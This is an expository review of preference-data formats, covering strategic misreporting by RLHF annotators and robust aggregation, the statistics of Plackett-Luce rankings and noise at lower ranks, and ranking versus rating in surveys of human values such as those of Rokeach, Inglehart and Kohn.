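Paid annotators may not care enough about a model to behave like strategic voters, and may care more about keeping their jobs. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI chose annotators for InstructGPT partly by whether they agreed with its researchers at least 75 per cent of the time. People who know about such a test have a reason to report what the researchers would prefer, whatever the answer format. Volunteers with strong political views, or companies whose products a chatbot might recommend, have more reason to try to steer the model.

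Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analysed what labelers could achieve by answering strategically. They assumed that each labeler compares fixed pairs of responses and values a response by a weighted sum of its known features. A labeler cares only about how the trained model behaves, and may answer as if they had different weights.

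One of their examples has two labelers and two features, here called brevity and warmth. The first labeler cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth. Response A scores ½ on both features, and response B scores ¾ on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both labelers are honest, a developer who maximises total utility trains the model to give A, with a total of 1 against ¾ for B. If the first labeler pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, A's apparent total falls to ½, below B's ¾, and the developer chooses B. The first labeler's utility rises from ½ to ¾, and the second's falls from ½ to 0. As in burying, the labeler gains by falsely claiming to dislike what makes the rival option attractive.

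Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, one strategic labeler can destroy almost all of the welfare that an existing RLHF method would otherwise achieve. The labeler pretends to care intensely about a feature that nobody values. The developer then switches to a response that has plenty of this feature, a tiny amount of what the labeler really wants and nothing that anyone else wants. This works only if the other labelers' preferences are so mild that one person's exaggerated weights can match all of theirs combined, so the result is weak evidence of how much damage a typical labeler would do.

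With k labelers, any strategyproof method may also achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible welfare, or a tenth with ten labelers. The proof uses Gibbard's theorem for rules that involve chance, which implies that a strategyproof method must be a random mixture of dictatorships and choices between two fixed options. Suppose each labeler has a different favourite that is worthless to everyone else, and all of them value the same second choice almost as highly. The ideal model would give that second choice, but a dictatorship always gives one person's favourite. If there are many options, a fixed pair will seldom include the shared second choice.

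### Taking the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues get around this result by adding an assumption and accepting a small incentive to misreport. Their method estimates each labeler's weights separately and then takes the median weight for each feature. To allow for errors in the estimates, it chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable weights consistent with the data.

The median limits the effect of exaggeration. Suppose five labelers give length the weights −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. The median is 1 and the mean is 0.6. If the second labeler claims a weight of −100, the mean drops to −19.2, but the median stays at 1. That labeler could move the median only by claiming a weight above 1, which would move it further from their true weight of −1.

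The added assumption is that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour independently of the others. Each labeler then has a separate interest in each feature and never gains by misreporting one feature to influence another. This is a strong assumption for a language model, because an answer can hardly be both as short and as thorough as possible.

With n comparisons per labeler and d features, the most that anyone can gain by misreporting shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). If everyone is honest, the shortfall in welfare is at most of order

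√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

so the trained model approaches the best possible one only if there are many labelers and each answers a great many questions. To keep the second term from growing when the number of labelers doubles, each of them must answer four times as many. Full rankings might help, since a ranking of four responses carries about as much information as 3.8 comparisons, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove their results only for pairwise comparisons.

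### Exaggeration and payment

Annotators can also gain influence without reversing any preference. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that ordinary RLHF is manipulable when people answer with Bradley-Terry noise, because the trained model responds to how strong each person's preferences appear to be. A person's influence on the model for a given pair of responses is proportional to how far their probability of choosing one of them is from one half. For example, someone with a mild preference who would honestly choose a response 60 per cent of the time has a distance of 0.1. Choosing it every time raises the distance to 0.5 and gives them five times the influence. Rankings can be manipulated in the same way, since an annotator can hide their doubts by always giving the order they think most likely.

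Developers could also pay people to answer truthfully. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older methods of doing this, such as the Bayesian truth serum, for matters of opinion, where answers can't be checked against a known truth. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many applications. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that research on annotators' incentives typically assumes contracted professionals, while some preference data comes from ordinary users. It instead proposes filtering and weighting users' answers by a signal of their quality.

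### A false last place in a reward model

No study appears to have directly tested whether full rankings or best choices make a reward model easier to manipulate. But the Plackett-Luce formula shows how much influence falsely ranking an option last would have.

The slope used to calculate Fisher information also measures how strongly one answer pushes an option's estimated utility up or down. The table shows this effect for a menu of four options that the reward model currently rates as equal.

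| Place in the annotator's answer | Full ranking, Plackett-Luce | Full ranking, split into pairs | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.75 | +1.5 | +0.75 |
| Second | +0.42 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| Third | −0.08 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Last | −1.08 | −1.5 | −0.25 |

Under Plackett-Luce, last place has the strongest pull of any position because the option has lost at all three steps. With four equal options, moving a rival from second to last changes its pull from +0.42 to −1.08. If the annotator only picks the best option, the rival gets −0.25 whether the annotator thinks it second best or worst, so pretending it is worst gains nothing. The pull of last place also grows with the number of options, reaching −1.83 for nine equal options, and with the strength of the rival. A rival of strength 4 ranked last behind options of strengths 2, 1 and 1, in that order, gets a pull of −1.97.

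The columns are not comparable in absolute size, because each method also collects a different total amount of information. It is fairer to compare how many annotators it takes to change the order of the scores. Suppose, as in the five-voter example, that some annotators honestly rank A, B, C and the rest prefer B, A, C but report B, C, A. With best choices, B's supporters must make up more than half of the annotators to put B ahead. They need more than a third if the developer splits the rankings into pairs, and about 31 per cent with the Plackett-Luce formula.

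Burying also distorts what the reward model learns about bad responses. If 40 per cent of annotators bury A in this way, the Plackett-Luce formula gives A 32 per cent of the total strength, B 53 per cent and C 15 per cent. The model would then predict that people prefer C to A 31 per cent of the time, although nobody does. If C tells a tenant to threaten the landlord, a dispute between supporters of two good answers has made a harmful one look better than it is. A developer who collects full rankings to learn what people dislike would find the data least reliable on that question.

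Annotators asked only for their best choice can also answer strategically, by naming a compromise instead of their favourite. If the nine voters were annotators and the two C supporters did this, C's share of the best choices would fall from 22 per cent to zero, and the developer would conclude that C was nobody's favourite.

Best choices prevent burying only when the annotator's favourite is among the options. An annotator who favours B but has to choose between A and C can pick C to bury A, so pairwise comparisons give many opportunities for burying. With best-worst choices, the annotator also names the worst option, and can therefore bury a rival without ranking the rest.

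Annotators usually have less information than voters. They don't see each other's answers, and they may not know which response is the main rival to their favourite or how the developer will combine the data. This probably makes precise tactics rare, but an annotator with a political aim needs little information to keep ranking one side's responses last.

A developer could look for annotators who repeatedly rank widely liked responses at the bottom. But some of these annotators would sincerely dislike those responses, and discarding their answers would remove the disagreement that full rankings can reveal.

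## Survey experiments on whether lower ranks are noisier

People who answer honestly may still carelessly rank the options they dislike, perhaps because they find those options hard to tell apart or get bored before they reach the bottom of the list. Economists and marketing researchers have looked for evidence of this since the early 1980s, mostly in surveys where people rank products, and for about thirty years most thought they had found it.

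### Estimates that shrink with rank depth

The Plackett-Luce model uses the same strengths at every step of a ranking, so first choices, top-2 rankings and full rankings should all give the same estimates apart from sampling error. Analysts test this by fitting the model once with strengths shared across ranks and once with separate strengths for each rank, then checking whether the second version fits better than chance would explain.

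Real rankings often fail this test. Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, trace the finding to Chapman and Staelin, who reported in 1982 that estimates changed with rank depth. Hausman and Ruud found in 1987, using rankings of car phones, that the estimates often fell steadily towards zero as they added each lower rank. In 1992, Ben-Akiva, Morikawa and Shiroishi found that most weights shrank, but the constants that measure each alternative's basic appeal sometimes grew.

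This shrinking is called attenuation. Utilities can be estimated from choices only relative to the size of the random part, so extra noise at the lower ranks would produce this pattern. The usual interpretation is that people know what they like best and are less sure about the rest. Hausman and Ruud built this into their model by multiplying all utilities at each rank by a scale, which is 1 for the first choice and may be lower afterwards. If A is four times as strong as B, a scale of 0.5 reduces the odds of choosing A over B from 4:1 to 2:1. Other analysts drop the lower ranks when the test fails.

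### Coherent rankings that fail the test

Yan and Yoo showed that people who rank with perfect coherence can produce the same pattern. In their example, each simulated person draws one utility for each of three options and ranks the options by those utilities, without slips or fatigue. The fixed parts of the utilities are 2.22 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. The random part has the same variance as in the standard model but a uniform distribution, so every value between two limits is equally likely.

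With unlimited data, the standard model puts A 2.213 and B 1.273 above C when fitted to first choices, but A 1.845 and B 0.882 above C when fitted to full rankings. The underlying rankings explain the drop. Of every 96 people, 64 put A first, 25 put B first and 7 put C first. Among the 64 who put A first, 44 put B second and 20 put C second.

| Comparison | Odds from first choices | Odds at the second choice, once the third option is gone |
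|---|---|---|
| A over C | 9.1 | 4.0 |
| B over C | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| A over B | 2.6 | 2.5 |

The people in the example never changed their minds, but an analyst who assumes Gumbel noise expects the two columns to match, and will conclude that people became less decisive after their first choice. C rarely comes first because uniform noise has no long tail, so a weak option can't get the extreme draw it would need to beat strong rivals. It has a much better chance of beating one mediocre rival for second place.

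The example also reproduces the messier pattern. Measuring everything relative to B instead of C raises the estimated gap between A and B slightly, from 0.940 to 0.963, but lowers the estimated gap between B and C from 1.273 to 0.882.

Adding the lower ranks makes predictions worse here. The estimates from first choices reproduce the first-choice shares exactly, but the estimates from full rankings predict that C will come first 10.3 per cent of the time, instead of the true 7.3 per cent.

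In simulated surveys based on this example, the consistency test should have rejected coherent rankers 5 per cent of the time, and it did so at about that rate when the noise was Gumbel. With uniform noise, it rejected them in 22 per cent of surveys with 100 people and 79 per cent of surveys with 500. Hausman and Ruud's model put the scale of the second choice at about 0.65 to 0.68, although the second choice was no noisier than the first. Normal and logistic noise gave similar results. With two-humped noise, the scale fell below 0.5.

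Yan and Yoo also simulated 1,195 people ranking four electricity suppliers, with fixed utilities taken from a real survey. The average scale of the third choice was between 0.37 and 0.64, depending on the shape of the noise, and the test of all ranks rejected at least 98.9 per cent of the simulated surveys. An analyst who finds scales of this size in a real survey therefore can't tell from them whether anyone was careless. A larger sample only makes the false rejection more certain.

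### Normal noise in place of Gumbel noise

If the Gumbel assumption causes the attenuation, a model with a different noise distribution should show less of it. In *On the use of probit based models for ranking data analysis*, Nair, Bhat and colleagues tried normal noise, which gives the rank-ordered probit model. Its ranking probabilities do not factorise into separate choices, which for years made the model too slow for most uses.

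The study began with a simulation of coherent people ranking eight options. When the true noise was normal, uniform or logistic, attenuation was much weaker under the probit than under the other model. With Gumbel noise, the probit's estimates grew with rank depth. Neither model is safe in every case, but the probit handled a wider range of noise.

They then compared four models on two real surveys, with and without a separate scale for each rank. In the first, 91 Dutch students ranked six gaming platforms. In the second, Hong Kong minibus operators gave 903 rankings of four hypothetical buses that differed in fuel, price, range and other features. A log-likelihood closer to zero means a better fit.

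| Model | Gaming platforms | Buses |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel noise, same scale at every rank | −517.4 | −2,489.5 |
| Gumbel noise, separate scales | −513.1 | −2,419.9 |
| Normal noise, same scale at every rank | −507.3 | −2,416.7 |
| Normal noise, separate scales | −506.4 | −2,402.5 |

In both surveys, switching to normal noise improved the fit more than adding separate scales did. For the gaming platforms, the scales no longer differed significantly from 1 under normal noise. Nair and colleagues take this as very strong evidence that the students' lower ranks were reliable. That seems too confident with only 91 students, especially since the estimated scales were still below 1 at every later rank and generally fell further down the ranking.

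The bus survey is ten times as large, and its results are more mixed. Separate scales improved the log-likelihood by 69.7 under Gumbel noise but only 14.2 under normal noise, so about four fifths of the apparent unreliability came from the choice of noise distribution. The remaining fifth was still statistically significant, so some of the lower ranks were probably noisier, but far less so than they appeared under the standard model.

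Separate scales also made the models worse at predicting which option people would rank last. In the bus survey, the log-likelihood of the last places fell from −1,141.8 to −1,161.1 under Gumbel noise and from −1,135.1 to −1,147.0 under normal noise. A model that treats the late choices as noisy makes vague predictions about the bottom of the list, and the operators' last places were more predictable than those predictions implied.

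### Differences between people that look like noise

Attenuation can also arise because people disagree. Suppose everyone follows the Plackett-Luce model perfectly, but half of the population gives A, B and C strengths of 8, 1 and 1, while the other half gives them 1, 8 and 1. Then 45 per cent put B first and 10 per cent put C first, so the first choices favour B over C by 4.5 to 1. Among those who put A first, however, the odds of B over C are only 1.2 to 1, because nearly all of them belong to the first half, which is indifferent between B and C. An analyst who fits one set of strengths to everyone would think that people had started guessing after their first choice.

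In *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items*, Allison and Christakis (1994) note that differences between individuals can mimic differences between early and late ranks in this way. They analysed how 413 physicians ranked eight kinds of life support, from the one they would be most likely to withdraw to the least likely. The early and late ranks clearly differed (chi-square 74.3, 7 degrees of freedom), but the late ranks were hardly any noisier. The standard deviation of the eight estimated utilities, which should shrink if people choose more randomly, was 0.810 for the early ranks and 0.767 for the late ones.

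Ranks can therefore fail the consistency test without attenuation. The physicians' late ranks differed from their early ones mainly in which treatments they favoured, so an analyst who discarded the late ranks as noise would have lost fairly orderly data.

### Tests that don't assume a noise distribution

A researcher can check for carelessness without choosing between Gumbel and normal noise by randomly splitting respondents into two groups. The first group chooses between B and C, and the second ranks A, B and C. If each person ranks by a single set of utilities, and A's presence does not change how people see B and C, the share choosing B in the first group should equal the share ranking B above C in the second. This holds for any noise distribution and any mixture of people.

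In Yan and Yoo's uniform example, both shares would be 72 per cent. If people instead chose their favourite sincerely and then guessed, the choice group's share would stay at 72 per cent, but the ranking group's would fall to 59 per cent. This difference would be easy to detect with a few hundred people in each group.

With three options, first-choice shares determine how many people hold each ranking, as *A framework for analyzing rank ordered data with application to automobile demand* (2009) also shows. The researcher can therefore check every ranking separately. In the uniform example, the share of people ranking the options A, B, C should be 46 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if people guessed after their first choice.

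A mismatch could come from carelessness or from A's presence, which may affect how people compare B and C. It would point to carelessness if the ranking group's lower ranks were consistently closer to an even split, and to A's presence if they shifted systematically towards one option.

Yan and Yoo originally proposed another test: estimating the weights on product features without assuming a noise distribution, then checking whether they stay the same as lower ranks are added. They later built a suitable estimator in *Semiparametric estimation of the random utility model with rank-ordered choice data* (Yan and Yoo, 2019). It chooses the weights that correctly order as many pairs within people's rankings as possible. It assumes only that, for any two options, people more often rank the one with the higher fixed utility above the other. With full rankings, it also allows people's weights to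 differ, within limits. However, at least one feature, such as price, must vary continuously, and the basic version needs eight times as many people to halve the error, while standard methods need four times as many.

This estimator would be well suited to testing whether people use different criteria for the lower ranks, but poorly suited to testing whether they apply the same criteria more carelessly, because it recovers only the ratios between weights. For example, if price and range both count half as much at the third rank as at the first, their ratio does not change.

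### What real noise would cost

Suppose the lower ranks really are noisier, and the scales for the three steps of a four-option ranking are 1, 0.7 and 0.4. Multiplying utilities by a scale multiplies the Fisher information of a step by the square of that scale. For options of equal strength, the information in a full ranking is then

1² × 0.75 + 0.7² × 0.67 + 0.4² × 0.50 = 1.16

instead of the 1.92 that it would be without the extra noise. A full ranking is still worth 1.5 best choices. Almost all of the gain comes from the second rank, because a top-2 ranking already contributes 1.08. The third step, which orders the two least-liked options, adds only 0.08.

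These figures assume that the analyst knows the scales. If the analyst ignores them and fits the ordinary Plackett-Luce model, the estimated gaps between nearly equal options will be about 74 per cent of their true size. Whether this is worse than discarding the lower ranks depends on the size of the survey. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in an estimated gap whose true size is 0.69 (odds of 2 to 1). The numbers are approximate because they come from the formulas for nearly equal options.

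| Analysis | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| First choices only | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Full rankings, extra noise ignored | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Full rankings, scales known | 0.23 | 0.07 |

With 100 people, even the naive analysis of full rankings does slightly better than using only first choices, because its lower random error makes up for its bias. With more than about 150 people it does worse, because more answers reduce the random error but not the bias.

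In practice, the analyst must estimate the scales from the same data, which reduces the gain. If the later scales can take any value, only the first choices show how large the gaps are overall, and later choices show only their relative sizes. In Nair and colleagues' simulations, models with separate scales gave stable estimates at every depth, but those estimates varied more from sample to sample than those of the simpler models.

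Uniform shrinkage would preserve the order of the options, but the shrinkage is uneven when their strengths differ widely. People compare strong options mostly in the early, careful steps and weak ones mostly in the late, careless steps, so the gaps between disliked options shrink most. A reward model trained on such rankings could accurately identify the best of several good responses but understate how much worse a harmful response is than an unhelpful one.

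### People who can rank only part of a list

A scale for each rank treats everyone as equally unsure at that rank. But some people may be able to rank the whole list, while others know only their favourite. Fok, Paap and Van Dijk (2012), in *A rank-ordered logit model with unobserved heterogeneity in ranking capabilities*, divide people into groups that differ in how many options they can rank by preference. People order the remaining options at random. The analyst does not know who belongs to which group, and estimates the group sizes together with the preferences.

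The two kinds of noise are hard to tell apart from a single step of the ranking. Suppose A has already been ranked, and B is twice as strong as C. People who can rank put B next two thirds of the time, and people who guess do so half the time. If half the people guess, B comes next 58 per cent of the time, which is odds of 1.4 to 1. A model in which everyone is equally unsure would fit this just as well with a scale of 0.49.

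Longer rankings can show whether everyone is half as careful at the second rank or half the people are guessing. People who guess at the second rank also guess at the third, while careful people are careful at both. The distinction matters when analysts decide what to discard. In the first case, every second rank is weak evidence. In the second, the careful half's lower ranks are as good as their first choices, and dropping everyone's lower ranks would waste them.

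Researchers can also let people say when they have no preference. Allison and Christakis let physicians give several treatments the same rank. Of the 466 who answered the question, 53 ranked all eight treatments equally and 203 gave some ties, so only 45 per cent produced a complete ranking. A survey that required complete rankings would have forced the rest to invent distinctions.

Allison and Christakis assumed that a physician who tied two treatments had a preference between them that the survey did not record. A tie that expresses real indifference needs a different model.

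### Asking for a choice or a ranking

If ranking tires or confuses people, it might also affect their first choice. Researchers can test this by asking some people to choose and others to rank, then comparing the choices with the first places in the rankings, as Caparrós, Oviedo and Campos did in 2008. *The Apple and Your Eye* (Schechter, 2009) reports that they found similar results from the two formats, and that the discrepancies in earlier studies came largely from differences in experimental design rather than from how people think when they choose or rank.

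If this holds generally, asking for a ranking carries little statistical risk, because an analyst who distrusts the lower ranks can drop them and still have data as good as a choice survey would have produced. The comparison leaves out the lower ranks, so it does not show that they are reliable.

Ranking takes more time and effort than choosing, though the evidence on that is weaker. Yan and Yoo, like Nair and colleagues, describe rankings as about as easy to collect as choices, but neither team timed respondents. Bergland (1993), however, reviews surveys in which people ranked environmental policies with different prices, and reports in *Estimation of Stated Preferences from Incomplete Rankings* that the lists were typically long, the options often seemed alike, and people found the task very difficult.

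With scales of 1, 0.7 and 0.4, a full ranking of four options is worth collecting only if it takes less than 1.5 times as long as a best choice. Without the extra noise, the limit would be 2.56 times. Staying under 1.5 might still be realistic if most of the time goes into reading four long responses, but it is unlikely if the options are four familiar brand names.

How sure people are may depend more on the options than on the rank. In the experiment that Schechter analysed, 135 people ranked five varieties of apple by how good they looked to eat, then by taste while blindfolded. Judging by looks, 59 per cent put Red Delicious last, while 43 per cent put Jonagold first. People would not have agreed more about the worst apple than about the best if the bottom ranks had been mostly guesswork.

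In the blind tasting, people no longer agreed on which apple was best or worst. No apple got more than 30 per cent of the first places or 31 per cent of the last places, and only 25 per cent of people put Red Delicious last. Their dislike of it had been consistent but partly mistaken. When people reliably rank an option last, they show what they expect to dislike, which may differ from what they dislike once they have tried it.

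### Ranking from the bottom

Plackett-Luce describes a person who picks the best option first and works down. The same formula can describe a person who eliminates the worst option first if it uses inverse strengths, so that an option half as strong is twice as likely to be eliminated. The two models give different probabilities for the same ranking. If A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, C comes last with probability 0.61 when people rank from the top and 1/(1/4 + 1/2 + 1), or 0.57, when they eliminate from the bottom.

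| Ranking | From the top | From the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| A, C, B | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| B, A, C | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| B, C, A | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| C, A, B | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| C, B, A | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In both models, A beats B two thirds of the time and B beats C two thirds of the time, so pairwise comparisons cannot distinguish the models. Bergland credits Block and Marschak with the result that, for three options, the two directions agree only when people are indifferent between all of them. Because the Gumbel distribution is asymmetric, eliminating from the bottom is equivalent to ranking by utilities whose noise has its long tail on the left rather than the right. *Learning Rich Rankings* points out that, even with richer choice models, repeated elimination generally produces a different family of rankings from repeated selection.

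An analyst who assumes the wrong ranking direction can create attenuation. If people followed the right-hand column and the analyst fitted the usual top-down model, the estimated utilities of A and B relative to C would be 1.76 and 1.00 from first choices, but 1.30 and 0.61 from full rankings, compared with true values of 1.39 and 0.69. The standard test would indicate that people became careless towards the bottom, even though they were most consistent when choosing the worst option.

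Normal noise is symmetric, so a probit gives the same model whether people rank from best to worst or from worst to best. Schechter therefore prefers it when people may not think from best to worst, for instance if they pick their favourite and least favourite first and then sort the middle. But the Gumbel model gave quite similar estimates in the apple data, and Allison and Christakis say that symmetric models typically change little. The bus survey shows that the choice of model can matter more.

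### Naming the best and the worst

Best-worst choice avoids the middle of the ranking, where options may be hardest to tell apart. In *A Representation Theorem for Finite Best-Worst Random Utility Models*, Colonius (2020) traces the theory to the psychologist A. A. J. Marley, who in 1968 studied rankings built from a mixture of best and worst choices. Finn and Louviere turned the idea into a survey task in 1992.

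If a person names A as best and D as worst out of four options, the researcher can infer what that person would choose from 9 of the 11 possible menus. The exceptions are {B, C} and {B, C, D}. Knowing only the best option is enough for 7 menus, and knowing the top two in order is enough for 10.

Analysts often treat a best-worst answer as two separate choices. The person picks the best option, then picks the worst of the rest with probabilities proportional to the inverse of each option's strength. This shortcut combines the top-down and bottom-up models. With strengths of 4, 2, 1 and 1, it gives "A best, D worst" a probability of 0.200, compared with 0.208 under Plackett-Luce, a small error in this case. The larger assumption is that people reject options for lacking the same qualities that make them choose others. Someone might pick one chatbot answer because it is clear and reject another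 because it is insulting, but the shortcut would measure both judgements on one scale.

Colonius found necessary and sufficient conditions for best-worst answers to be compatible with some random utility model, whatever its noise distribution. The simplest condition is that adding an option to a menu cannot increase the share of people who name A as best and B as worst, because anyone who ranks them first and last on the larger menu would also do so on the smaller one. The other conditions compare more menus in a similar way. A researcher who collects best-worst choices from overlapping menus can therefore test whether people's dislikes are consistent with their likes without assuming that the two are equally noisy.

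## Rankings and top picks in surveys of human values

Social scientists have asked people to rank values since at least the 1930s, and their standard questionnaires use several of the formats compared so far. The psychologist Milton Rokeach had people rank 18 "terminal" values, such as freedom and wisdom, and then 18 "instrumental" ones, such as being honest or polite. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart asked only for a first and a second choice from four national goals. GESIS's *Value Orientation (Inglehart Materialism/Postmaterialism Items)* lists these as maintaining order, giving people more say in government decisions, fighting rising prices and protecting freedom of speech. According to *The Effect of Economic Priorities on the Measurement of Value Change*, people who choose order and prices count as materialists, those who choose the other two count as postmaterialists, and everyone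 else is mixed.

In the World Values Survey, people answer Inglehart's question and also pick up to five of 11 qualities that children might learn at home. The sociologist Melvin Kohn used a longer task with 13 qualities, in which people named the three most desirable and the best of those, then the three least important and the least important of all.

| Survey question | Options | What people report | Pairs settled |
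|---|---|---|---|
| Rokeach, each list | 18 | Full ranking | 153 of 153 |
| Inglehart | 4 | First and second choice | 5 of 6 |
| World Values Survey | 11 | Five picks, unordered | 30 of 55 |
| Kohn | 13 | Top three and bottom three, with the best and worst | 55 of 78 |

Kohn's questions put 55 pairs of values in order, 23 of them through the questions about the bottom of the list. Some users of Rokeach's lists have left out the bottom ranks. In the University of Colorado's *Rokeach Values Survey*, people rank only their top five values, which orders 75 pairs and leaves the order of the other 13 values unknown.

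### Rating and ranking the same qualities

Alwin and Krosnick (1985), in *The measurement of values in surveys*, compared Kohn's task with ratings using data from the 1980 General Social Survey. This large American interview survey randomly gave some people Kohn's task and others a rating task. The raters judged each quality separately, from "not at all important" to "extremely important". *The Measurement of Values for Children*, a report on the same experiment, gives results for 655 parents who ranked and 318 who rated.

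The two groups agreed closely on the average importance of the qualities. Both put honesty first and acting as a boy or girl should last, and the correlation between the two orders was 0.966, where 1 would mean identical orders. But the average ratings differed little across the qualities, and even the lowest was close to "very important".

Rankings and ratings gave different results for which values go together. The researchers used factor analysis to look for a few underlying dimensions that could explain the correlations between answers. The rankings gave one dimension, with conformity (obedience, good manners, cleanliness) at one end and self-direction (good judgement, responsibility, curiosity) at the other. The ratings gave two dimensions, conformity and self-direction, with a correlation of 0.68, so parents who rated one highly tended to rate the other highly too.

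Those parents may have wanted both, or they may have given high marks to everything. To account for the second possibility, the report calculated the difference between the two rating dimensions. Education, occupation, income, race and religion explained 27 per cent of the variance in this difference, compared with 44 per cent for the ranking dimension. The report counts this in favour of rankings, though the single dimension fitted the rankings poorly, scoring 0.66 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit.

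Krosnick and Alwin (1988), in *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis*, found more support for the idea that some raters had avoided hard choices. When they removed people who had rated all the qualities as equally and highly desirable, the ratings results resembled the rankings results. But this method also removes anyone who thought carefully and concluded that the qualities were equally important.

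### The least important qualities

Kohn's questions about the bottom of the list hardly affected the average order of the 13 qualities. Ordering the qualities only by how many parents put each in their top three gives a correlation of 0.957 with the order from the ratings, compared with 0.966 for the whole task.

The bottom questions did correct one clear mistake. In 1980, more parents put curiosity in their top three than self-control (17 against 14 per cent), but self-control had the higher average once the lower levels were counted, and it also scored higher in the ratings. When the survey repeated the task with adults in 1984, 37 per cent put curiosity in their bottom three, compared with 15 per cent for self-control. Curiosity divides people, probably because it is one of the strongest markers of self-direction, and top picks alone don't show how many people rank it low.

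The 1984 survey also tested how much the order of the list affects people's answers. *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1987) reports that 905 people saw the 13 qualities in the usual order and 446 saw them reversed.

| Quality | Top three, usual order | Top three, reversed | Bottom three, usual order | Bottom three, reversed |
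|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good manners (1st on the usual list) | 26.4% | 10.1% | 20.7% | 25.8% |
| Honest (3rd) | 65.7% | 48.4% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| Acts like a boy or girl (7th) | 3.1% | 2.7% | 75.1% | 75.3% |
| Considerate (11th) | 24.9% | 39.5% | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Curious (12th) | 17.9% | 24.9% | 36.7% | 33.2% |

People put seven of the 13 qualities in their top three significantly more often when those qualities came nearer the start of the list. Many people, especially those with less education and smaller vocabularies, apparently picked the first acceptable qualities they read. List order significantly affected bottom-three choices for only one quality, good manners.

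The order of the list mattered less when people chose the least important qualities, the opposite of what one would expect if they were guessing. People may be surer about what they reject, but Krosnick and Alwin think the order mattered less because people always answered this question second, after they had read the list and removed three qualities from it. Asking some people for the least important qualities first would distinguish between the two explanations.

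*The Stability of Values and Value Systems* (Hollen, 1967) measured how consistently students ranked values. They ranked early versions of Rokeach's lists, with 12 values each, and ranked them again seven weeks later. In one group of 210 students, the median correlation between a person's two rankings was 0.65, about what one would get if every value moved three places. Values near the top and bottom moved less than those in the middle.

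Part of that pattern comes from the ranking format, since the first and last values have only one neighbour to swap places with. Still, if students had filled in the last few places at random, the value in last place should have moved at least as much as those just above it. The middle of the list seems to have been the least reliable part, and Kohn's task leaves that part unordered.

None of these formats shows whether people dislike the values they put last. People answering Kohn's question are told that all the qualities may be desirable before they pick the least important ones, so a parent who puts cleanliness last may still want a clean child.

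### Ranks that add up to a constant

The main statistical objection to ranking values is that the ranks always have the same sum. Everyone who ranks four goals uses the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, which add up to 10, so moving one goal up means moving another down. Psychologists call such scores ipsative.

This forces the correlations to be negative on average. Let r₁ to r_K be the ranks a person gives to K options. Their sum is the same for everyone, so its covariance with any one rank is zero:

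Var(r₁) + Cov(r₁, r₂) + … + Cov(r₁, r_K) = 0

The covariances between the first option and the others therefore add up to minus its variance. If all the options have equal variances, dividing by that variance shows that the K − 1 correlations add up to −1, so their average is

−1/(K − 1)

That is −0.06 for Rokeach's 18 values and −0.33 for Inglehart's four goals. It would be −0.10 for the World Values Survey's list if everyone picked exactly five qualities.

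Clemans (1966), in *An Analytical and Empirical Examination of Some Properties of Ipsative Measures*, considered the effect of subtracting each person's average from their unconstrained scores. If the original scores are unrelated, or all have the same positive correlation with each other, every correlation becomes exactly −1/(K − 1). A population in which people who care about one goal tend to care about all of them can therefore look identical to one in which the goals are unrelated, and in both cases the goals will seem to conflict.

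Rankings still contain evidence about which values go together, in how the correlations differ from that average. Suppose half of a population puts free speech and more say in government in the top two places, the other half puts order and prices there, and everyone orders the goals within each pair at random. The correlation is then +0.6 within each pair and −0.8 between goals from different pairs. The average is still −0.33, as it would be if everyone ranked all four goals at random.

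The right comparison is therefore with −0.33 rather than zero, which matters in a dispute about Inglehart's question. Davis and Davenport argued that his index was invalid because people's first and second choices were randomly related. Inglehart and Abramson replied in *Measuring Postmaterialism* that this argument relied on unwarranted assumptions about how answers with a fixed sum should be related. After someone chooses free speech, only one of the three remaining goals is postmaterialist, so a random second choice would produce a mixed pair two thirds of the time.

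The fixed sum is most troublesome when researchers infer a conflict from factor analysis. Each dimension they find in rankings must have both positive and negative options, because the weights add up to zero. The format guarantees that some options will be opposed, but does not determine which ones.

Hino and Imai (2008), in *Ranking vs. Rating*, tested whether this explains the divide between materialists and postmaterialists. In a 2007 survey in Japan, they randomly assigned people to rank or rate a longer list of 12 national goals. The rankings again put the two kinds of goals at opposite ends of one dimension, apart from two materialist goals that did not fit it clearly. In the ratings, all 12 goals fell on the same side of the dimension. Hino and Imai then used one model to estimate the unconstrained scores behind the rankings and another to remove people's general tendency to give high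 ratings. After these corrections, materialist and postmaterialist attitudes correlated positively in both the rankings (0.42) and the ratings (0.79). They concluded that the divide was an artefact of the format and of unsuitable factor analysis.

The figure of 0.42 is less certain than it looks. Rankings don't record how much people value the goals overall, so the model assumes that each goal reflects either materialist or postmaterialist attitudes, never both. The analysis also covers only the 522 people who gave complete and consistent rankings, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

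### Why researchers still force a choice

Defenders of rankings reply that people also have to make trade-offs in life. Inglehart argued that values are about priorities, so a survey should make people choose. Hollen made the same case for Rokeach's lists, because pursuing one goal often means giving up part of another. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) gives the example of going to church, which might serve tradition and security but work against self-direction and stimulation.

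This is a good reason to use rankings when predicting which of two values someone would sacrifice. But people who put order last may still care about it, and they may not object to a policy that improved both order and free speech. The negative correlations reflect competition for places on a list, and whether the values also compete in practice depends on the decision.

### Best-worst versions of Schwartz's survey

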